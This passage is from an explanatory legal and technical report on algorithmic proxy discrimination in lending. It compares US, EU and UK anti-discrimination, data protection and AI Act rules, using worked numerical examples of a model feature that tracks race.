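| Decides by neighbourhood | 80 points | 100 points | 80 points |
| Decides by race | 100 points | 80 points | 64 points |

Placing every applicant in the more likely group overstates the first lender's gap and understates the second's. Splitting applicants by probability measures the first lender's gap correctly, because its decisions depend only on the information behind the estimate. This method does worst with the second lender, whose loan officers see something the estimate doesn't include. A lender can therefore underestimate the gap where its staff discriminate most directly.

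In 2013 the car lender Ally Financial agreed to pay $98 million after the CFPB and the Justice Department estimated borrowers' race from their surnames and addresses and concluded that minority borrowers had paid more for their loans. The industry still cites the CFPB's cases against car lenders as an abuse of disparate impact.

During the 2026 rulemaking, lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep estimating race to check their own lending for discrimination, since housing law and state laws still hold them responsible for discriminatory effects. The CFPB neither prohibited the practice nor confirmed that it was lawful. It said that guidance on compliance with the Act would be too detailed for a regulation, and that it had no authority to explain other laws. A plaintiff may also be able to obtain the results of a lender's analysis, because Regulation B keeps some self-tests confidential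 but does not protect analyses of existing loan files.

### A proxy that nobody designed

Suppose a credit card company trains a model on applicants' bank transactions. The model isn't given their race or address. During training, one of its internal quantities, G, comes to separate applicants by the shops they use, and therefore largely by neighbourhood, though nobody at the company planned this. Equal numbers of Black and White people apply, and G is "high" for 90% of the White applicants and 10% of the Black applicants.

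In each group, the model approves 50% of applicants and rejects 20% regardless of G. The other 30% are borderline, and the model approves them only if G is high. Borderline applicants with high G make up 27% of White applicants and 3% of Black applicants, so the model approves 77% of White applicants and 53% of Black applicants in total.

An auditor knows the race of enough volunteers to run the usual tests. A probe of G predicts race with 90% accuracy. When she sets G to "high" for everyone, the model approves 80% of each group. By Datta and colleagues' measures, G has an association of 0.36 with race. Its influence is 0.15, because replacing an applicant's G with another applicant's would change its value half the time, and that change would alter the decision only for the 30% of applicants who are borderline.

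| Finding | If the law bans race as an input | If the law bans intentional discrimination | If the law bans unjustified effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decodability: a probe reads race with 90% accuracy | No breach, since race was never an input | No evidence of a purpose | No evidence of harm |
| Removal: holding G constant closes the gap | Decisions relied on G, but G is not the race field | Relevant if the company knew of this fix and refused it | A possible less harmful alternative |
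| Proxy use: association 0.36, influence 0.15 | A breach only if the ban covers stand-ins that the model computes | G works as a proxy, but nobody need have meant it to | Identifies the practice behind the gap |
| Approval rates of 77% and 53% | Irrelevant | Circumstantial evidence at most | The starting point of a claim |

If the law bans race only as an input, the probe's result mainly shows that the ban achieves little, because the transactions already revealed race. If a lender breached the ban whenever race could be decoded from its model, almost any lender with detailed data would be in breach.

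Talia Gillis's central argument in *The Input Fallacy* (2022) is that excluding race from a model's inputs cannot ensure that the model ignores it. She uses real mortgage data to simulate a lender that sets prices by machine learning, and finds that excluding the obvious proxies as well does not solve the problem. Including race can even narrow the gaps between groups. This can happen when a field predicts repayment well in one group and badly in another, because a model that cannot tell the groups apart has to treat the field the same way for both. Gillis concludes that regulators should test what a model does to borrowers instead of inspecting its inputs, even in disparate treatment cases.

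The auditor's tests show that G functions as a proxy, which is only half of what the CFPB's commentary requires under a ban on intentional discrimination. To show intent, she would need evidence about people, such as messages between the developers or a record of which models they rejected and why.

The audit may change the company's legal position, because the company now knows what G does and the commentary covers criteria "applied" with intent as well as those designed with it. But knowledge is not the same as intent. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about a hiring preference for veterans that mostly benefited men, the Supreme Court required proof that lawmakers had acted "because of" the harm to women and not merely "in spite of" it. A company that keeps G because it predicts repayment would say that it acts in spite of the gap. A plaintiff could respond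 with an argument that *Hazen Paper* left open, that the company knows G predicts repayment by sorting people by race and uses it for that reason. It is uncertain how a court would decide. A company that never ran the audit would be in a safer position, so the law gives companies a bad incentive not to check for discrimination.

The tests are most useful under an effects rule. The 24-point gap supports the initial claim, and the proxy-use result identifies which part of the model causes it. The company then has to show a business need. Suppose that 91.2% of borderline applicants with a high G would repay, compared with 84.8% of those with a low G, and that the company breaks even at 86%. Out of 1,000 applicants, it approves the 150 borderline ones with a high G and receives 7.8 more repayments than it needs to break even. If it held G constant and approved all 300 borderline applicants, 88%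 would repay, which is 6 more repayments than it needs. This alternative closes the gap and is still profitable, but it earns about a quarter less on these loans. Under the old commentary, the question was whether an alternative would serve the business need "as well". The auditor can use these figures to measure the lost profit, but not to decide whether the loss is too large.

### Why the proxy predicts repayment

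Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz define the problem more narrowly in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020). Under their definition, a neutral practice with a disparate impact is proxy discrimination only if its usefulness to the company comes at least partly from its link to the protected group. The company need not intend to discriminate. If race predicts repayment and the model has no better measure of whatever explains the correlation, training will lead the model to use a substitute for race. Removing obvious substitutes, such as ZIP codes, will lead it to use less obvious ones.

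The auditor's tests cannot detect proxy discrimination in this sense. Suppose that the company uses the same model in two cities, where borderline applicants repay at these rates:

| | City 1, G high | City 1, G low | City 2, G high | City 2, G low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 92% | 92% | 91.2% | 84.8% |
| Black applicants | 84% | 84% | 91.2% | 84.8% |
| All applicants | 91.2% | 84.8% | 91.2% | 84.8% |

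In City 1, G does not help predict repayment once race is known. It is useful to the company only because it sorts applicants by race. In City 2, knowing an applicant's race does not improve the prediction once G is known, perhaps because a large employer near some of the shops has closed. The probe, the removal test, the proxy-use measures and the approval rates give the same results in both cities, and G is worth the same amount to the company. Telling the two cities apart requires repayment records that include race.

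One remedy that Prince and Schwarcz discuss would have different effects in the two cities. The company includes race when it fits the model, so that G's weight doesn't reflect the predictive power of race. It then scores every applicant with the same average value for race. In City 1, G's weight falls to zero and every borderline applicant gets a predicted repayment rate of 88%. In City 2, G keeps its weight and the 24-point gap remains. An effects rule might still prohibit that gap if a less harmful alternative served the company as well.

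The remedy requires the company to use race as a variable while building the model, which is hard to reconcile with Regulation B even though no applicant's score depends on her own race. The legal scholar Pauline Kim argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that considering race when designing a model is not necessarily disparate treatment. But Regulation B bars lenders from considering race in any aspect of a credit transaction, and its commentary on scoring systems allows age as a variable but no other protected characteristic.

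The company would also need to know its customers' race. If it estimated race from their neighbourhoods, the estimate would be nearly the same as G, and the two cities would look alike again. Surnames would help distinguish the cities, but only as far as surnames reveal race among people who live in the same place.

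## Exact proxies and inferred data in European and British law

If the credit card company lent money in Britain or the European Union, a rejected applicant could sue without showing that anyone meant G to sort people by race. Under Regulation B, she would have to show that. British and EU equality law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way of achieving a legitimate aim.

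Direct and indirect discrimination resemble disparate treatment and disparate impact, but direct discrimination doesn't always require intent. It is also much harder to defend, because *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) points out that a company accused of it generally isn't allowed to justify what it did. Much therefore depends on whether a court treats a proxy as the characteristic itself.

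### Free swimming at pension age

Eastleigh Borough Council let people who had reached state pension age swim free. Mr and Mrs James were both 61. Pension age was 60 for women and 65 for men, so she swam free and he had to pay. The Court of Appeal found no direct discrimination because it judged the council by its reason for the policy, which was to help pensioners.

In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled for Mr James by three votes to two. The majority asked whether the council would have treated him the same way but for his sex. A woman his age, 61, would have swum for free, so he had suffered direct discrimination, whatever the council's motive. Lord Bridge called pensionable age "a shorthand expression" for 60 in a woman and 65 in a man.

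Lawyers cite the case for the principle that an exact proxy counts as the characteristic, but pension status predicts a swimmer's sex poorly. If the pool's customers were spread evenly over the ages from 55 to 74, with as many men as women at each age, 75% of the women and 50% of the men would have reached pension age. Someone who knew only a customer's pension status could then guess their sex correctly 62.5% of the time. They would have 0.05 bits of information about it, less than a tenth of what the lender's neighbourhood code provides about race.

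If age is also known, pension status shows the sex of everyone aged 60 to 64, but it adds no information about the sex of anyone else. An auditor who measured only the overall association between pension status and sex would probably clear the council. She would have to read the rule, or compare men and women of the same age, to see that sex alone decided who paid at 61.

This also explains the contrast with *Hazen Paper*, where the pension depended on years of service rather than age. Nobody could tell whether a 61-year-old had reached British pension age without knowing that person's sex.

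### Electricity meters and insurance premiums

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a much looser proxy in *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* (2015). An electricity company had placed the meters in one district of Dupnitsa about six metres above the ground, instead of the usual 1.7, to stop tampering. Most of the district's residents were Roma. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a grocer's shop there, complained that she could not read her meter. The company wanted claimants to prove their ethnicity, but the Court refused and asked only whether there was discrimination and whether it affected her (EU Law Analysis, 2015).

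The high meters inconvenienced everyone in the district, Roma or not. The Court held that they would still be direct discrimination if the company had installed them because most residents were Roma. This would be so even if the company was not hostile to Roma but acted on an honest belief that they were more likely to steal electricity.

If ethnicity was not the reason, the practice was indirect discrimination, and the company had to show that it could not protect its network in a less harmful way. The Court left that decision to the Bulgarian judges but indicated that the practice would probably fail this test, because it was offensive and stigmatising and stopped people from checking their consumption. The company agreed to lower the meters before the judges ruled, according to the Open Society Foundations' *Nikolova v CEZ Electricity*.

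A proxy can therefore lead to direct discrimination in two ways. In Eastleigh, the council had an innocent reason for its criterion, but the criterion itself depended on sex. In Dupnitsa, the criterion was only a district, and the claim depended on why the company had chosen it.

Once claimants establish facts that suggest discrimination, the other side has to disprove it. In *Danfoss* (1989), the Court applied this idea to a pay system so opaque that women could not tell why they earned less than men on average. A lender that can't explain why its model uses G could be in a similar position.

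*Test-Achats* (2011) concerned insurers' open use of sex as an input. An EU directive let member states allow insurers to charge men and women different premiums if accurate statistics supported the difference. The Court struck down that exception because it had no time limit and so defeated the directive's aim of equal treatment. From December 2012, insurers could no longer rely on accurate statistics to justify using sex to set an individual's premium.

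The European Commission's guidance on the ruling allowed insurers to keep using a factor correlated with sex if it affected risk in its own right. A car insurer could charge more for a powerful engine, even though men drive more powerful cars on average. It could not use the driver's height or weight as a substitute for sex. Similarly, in the earlier credit example, G predicted repayment in its own right in one city but only by revealing race in the other.

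### A proxy that training finds

Lawyers usually treat biased algorithms as indirect discrimination, because developers rarely enter race or sex as an input. *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth, 2023) argues that this focus is too narrow. It argues that a company can discriminate directly if its model learns a criterion with sex built into it, just as a council can by adopting one, and that neither needs to have intended it. Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring tool that had learned to mark down CVs from graduates of two all-women's colleges. Nobody had programmed it to prefer men, but only women could lose marks in this way.

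In their later paper with Hilde Weerts, the same three researchers split the question into two steps, which they call proxy capacity and proxy use. A court would ask whether a proxy is inextricably linked to the protected characteristic (capacity) and whether the system relies on it (use). These steps resemble the association and influence that Datta and colleagues measure in lending programs. The main difference is that the legal test requires a particular kind of link, which a high enough association score may not establish.

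Under a rival theory, using most learned proxies would not be direct discrimination. Campbell and Smith (2022), in *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, suggest that someone discriminates directly by regarding a person's protected characteristic as a reason to treat that person badly. Using a proxy that no employee had noticed would then be at most indirect discrimination. The theory fits *CHEZ* well but is hard to reconcile with *James*, since the council did not regard being a man as a reason to charge anyone.

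Suppose that a court follows *James*, which is still the leading British authority. The credit card company's model approves borderline applicants only if G is high. The table compares three criteria the model might have learned, with equal numbers of Black and White applicants.

| The model refuses borderline applicants if | Black applicants refused | White applicants refused | Information about race | Likely category |
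|---|---|---|---|---|
| G is low, and G matches race exactly | 100% | 0% | 1 bit | Direct |
| G is low, and G matches race for 90% of each group | 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits | Indirect, unless race was the reason |
| They belong to an association that has only Black members | 50% | 0% | 0.31 bits | Probably direct |

The first row is the simplest. The company would be liable even if G had emerged by accident and predicted repayment well.

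In the second row, the company refuses some White applicants and approves some Black applicants on the same criterion, so G is not an exact proxy for race, and the company could try to justify using it. The option of approving every borderline applicant, though less profitable, would be evidence that G was not necessary, but a court would have to decide how much profit a lender must give up.

Asking the "but for" question doesn't establish direct discrimination here. A refused Black applicant would have had a 90% chance of a high G if she had been White and had shopped where White applicants shop. But a similar counterfactual holds for almost any rule that disadvantages a group, so if it were enough to establish direct discrimination, indirect discrimination would hardly exist as a separate category.

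Using the proxy in the third row is probably direct discrimination, even though it has the weakest statistical link and the smallest gap in approvals. In *Dekker* (1990), the Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, since only women can be refused for that reason. It did not matter that most women are not pregnant. The same argument applies to membership in an association with only Black members, although a court could answer that joining is a choice. Datta and colleagues' strict definition would miss this proxy because it requires membership and race to determine each other.

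In *Bressol*, a case about university places in Belgium, Advocate General Sharpston's test required more than a one-way link. She proposed that discrimination is direct when the people who lose out coincide exactly with the protected group. The Court, however, treated the case as indirect discrimination.

An exactness requirement has two weaknesses. First, an auditor can't establish exactness from a sample. If G matches race for all 500 volunteers she tests, it could still be wrong for up to 0.6% of applicants at the usual 95% confidence level. In *James* the match followed from a statute and in *Dekker* from biology, but a feature that a network learned from shopping records has no such guarantee. Second, a lender could reverse an exact proxy at random for one applicant in a hundred. The resulting garbling would no longer be exact, but it would be almost as harmful to Black applicants. A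 lender that did this on purpose would probably lose under *CHEZ*, because race would be the reason for its criterion, but a lender whose training happened to produce the noisy version would have a chance to justify it.

Lowering the requirement to 90% would deal with both problems, but courts would then have to ban some useful predictors without hearing why the lender needs them, because direct discrimination has no justification stage. That would be a worse problem, and it is the strongest reason to require an exact proxy. Claimants can still challenge inexact proxies as indirect discrimination.

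### Facts that a reader can deduce

Equality law applies when a lender treats someone worse, but data protection law applies as soon as the lender stores or handles information about a person. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Britain kept in a similar form after leaving the EU, covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Article 9 bans the processing of "special categories" of data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. These categories include data revealing racial origin and data about health or sexual orientation.

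A Lithuanian anti-corruption law raised the question whether data can belong to a special category because of what can be inferred from it. The law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, including the name of a spouse or partner, and an ethics commission published the declarations online. A partner's name is not sensitive in itself, but Addleshaw Goddard's *CJEU issue decision on special category data* notes that a reader who learns that Mr X lives with Mr Y can infer Mr X's sexual orientation.

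In *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20, 2022), the Court of Justice held that publishing such names counts as processing special category data. Article 9 covers data that are "liable indirectly to reveal" a sensitive fact (quoted in Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*). In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the Court applied similar reasoning to orders from an online pharmacy. It held that the orders were health data even though a customer might be buying the medicine for somebody else, so the deduction does not have to be certain.

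Read literally, these rulings cover the lender's neighbourhood code, which lets a reader deduce race with 90% accuracy. They would also cover many surnames, so a lender would need an Article 9 exception even for routine tasks such as posting letters. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office avoids this result by looking at purpose. It treats a surname that suggests an ethnic group as special category data if an organisation uses it because of that association, for example to aim advertising at the group. British courts don't have to follow *OT*, which came after Britain left the EU. Lenders in the EU have no comparably clear limit to rely on.

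The same code can therefore have a different status under each body of law. Because of its 10% error rate, it would normally not count as race in a claim of direct discrimination, but it could still count as data that reveal race.

### Parameters and hidden states

Whether a language model contains personal data depends on whether one means its parameters, which are fixed by training and reflect the training data, or its hidden states, which are computed from each prompt and reflect what the user has just typed.

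In its discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), the Hamburg data protection authority concluded that storing a language model is not processing of personal data, because the model's parameters contain none. Training breaks text into tokens and turns them into numerical relationships, which in the authority's view lack a "direct, targeted association to individuals" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach*, 2024). On this view, people could still ask for access, correction or deletion, but only for the inputs and outputs of a system that uses the model.

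The argument from tokens is weak by itself. Two fields in loan data can each carry no information about race but determine it when combined. Similarly, even if no single parameter refers to a person, the parameters together may still contain information about that person. Language models can also repeat parts of their training data, as Germany's federal data protection commissioner acknowledged when opening a consultation on models that reproduce personal information verbatim (BfDI, 2025).

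The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a more empirical approach in Opinion 28/2024. Models trained on personal data are not always anonymous, so authorities have to examine each one. For a model to count as anonymous, it must be very unlikely that anyone could identify the people whose data went into it, or extract their data by querying it, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *EDPB issues Opinion on use of personal data in AI models*. The EDPB expects developers to consider attacks such as model inversion and attribute inference.

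This test concerns people in the training data. In the warfarin experiment, most of the gain over guessing would have been the same for patients who had never joined the study, so the small gap in accuracy between patients inside and outside the training data is closer to what the EDPB asks about. The opinion sets no threshold for this gap and, according to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*, does not cover special category data.

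Neither document resolves the question about hidden states. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that companies should treat stored states like the user's text, because their injectivity theorem implies that the states determine the prompt. The theorem doesn't contradict the Hamburg paper, since it doesn't cover whether anyone can recover training data from parameters. A model's parameters could be anonymous even if its states reveal a user's whole prompt.

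The theorem alone doesn't make the states personal data either. Under the GDPR, a person is identifiable if someone could identify her by means "reasonably likely to be used", taking into account cost, time and available technology. The test is what people can decode in practice, which depends on who holds the states.

| Who holds the states | What the holder can recover | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
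| The lender, with the model and the state at every position | The whole loan file, with SipIt | Personal data, if the file was |
| A thief with the model and only the last state | Often the topic and some of the words | Depends on whether what survives identifies anyone |
| A contractor with the states but no access to the model | Perhaps little, unless translation to a known model works | Uncertain |

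The last row reflects a 2025 ruling, *EDPS v SRB*, in which the Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data, meaning data with the identifying details removed, are not always personal data for every holder. The contractor's position could still change suddenly if someone leaked the model, because the previously unreadable numbers would become readable loan files.

The case for Nikolaou and colleagues' position is strong when applied to the lender itself. Suppose an applicant asks the lender to delete her file, and it deletes the text but keeps the hidden states in a cache so that the model can answer later questions faster. The lender could rebuild the file from the cache at any time. If the cache did not count as her data, the right to deletion would be nearly worthless.

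The definition of personal data was in dispute in 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. Under one change, data would not necessarily be personal merely because somebody could use them to identify an individual, which would have helped the contractor in the table. According to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), the member states rejected this change and kept the existing definition in the position they agreed on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they were willing to let developers use sensitive data in AI training under new safeguards. The European Parliament still had to settle its position before it could negotiate with the member states. In mid-November, coverage of the *Digitaler Omnibus* on the German news site netzpolitik.org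 still described the GDPR changes as planned, so the existing rules continued to apply.

### The ban on inferring race from biometric data

Unlike equality and data protection law, the EU's AI Act bans one kind of inference about race outright. Article 5(1)(g) prohibits one type of biometric categorisation, in which a system uses biometric data to sort individuals by any of several listed traits, including race, religion, political views and sexual orientation. Biometric data come from technical processing of physical or behavioural characteristics, such as a face or a voice. The ban therefore doesn't cover a credit model that uses only income and shopping records, even if a probe could easily read race from it.

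Suppose instead that the lender asks applicants for a video selfie to check their identity, and also uses the face embedding in its fraud score. Race can almost certainly be decoded from the embedding, but the system never outputs it. Does the ban apply?

Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the ban on biometric categorisation applies only when a system built for that purpose sorts people individually, on the basis of biometric data, to infer one of the listed traits. The law firm Stevens & Bolton notes in its summary that categorising means assigning an individual to a category. The guidelines' example of a banned system, also described in CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices*, analyses the photographs that social media users post and sorts the users by their assumed political orientation.

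On this reading, an embedding from which a probe could predict race does not put anybody in a racial category until somebody runs the probe. The opposite reading would ban far too much, because Glocker and colleagues could predict race even from the features of an X-ray network with random weights, and nobody would call that network a system for sorting people by race.

However, the wording does not require the category to appear in the output. If an engineer built a step that labelled each face by race and passed the label to the fraud score, the system would be categorising people even if no employee ever saw a label.

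The ban is harder to apply to a network that learns such a step in training. Its fraud score might depend on a direction in the hidden state that separates faces by race, just as the credit card company's model depended on G. The Act defines a biometric categorisation system as one "for the purpose of" assigning people to categories, and the lender would say that its system's purpose was to detect fraud. A regulator could reply that the system infers race to compute its score and that the ban covers use as well as design. The lender probably has the stronger argument, because the examples in the guidelines concern systems built to sort people by the trait. It would still have to answer a discrimination claim, where the system's purpose would matter less.

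The auditor also has a problem, because attaching a race probe to the face embedding creates a system that assigns individuals to racial categories on the basis of their biometric data. Her best protection is an exception for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, which the guidelines link to ensuring that data represent different groups fairly. The exception should cover a probe that she runs on a fixed test set to look for bias, but it would be much harder to argue that it covers a probe left running on every new customer.

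The ban in Article 5(1)(g) of the AI Act has applied since February 2025. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, amended the Act and added bans on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, but left Article 5(1)(g) unchanged.

The same regulation also made testing for bias easier through a new Article 4a, which lets more companies process special category data when this is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias, including companies whose systems the Act does not class as high-risk. The company must show that synthetic or anonymous data would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias. Article 4a is an exception to data protection law and does not lift the ban on biometric categorisation. It also forbids the company to let "other parties" access the data,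 so a lender may be able to test its model for racial bias itself but unable to give the race labels to an independent auditor.
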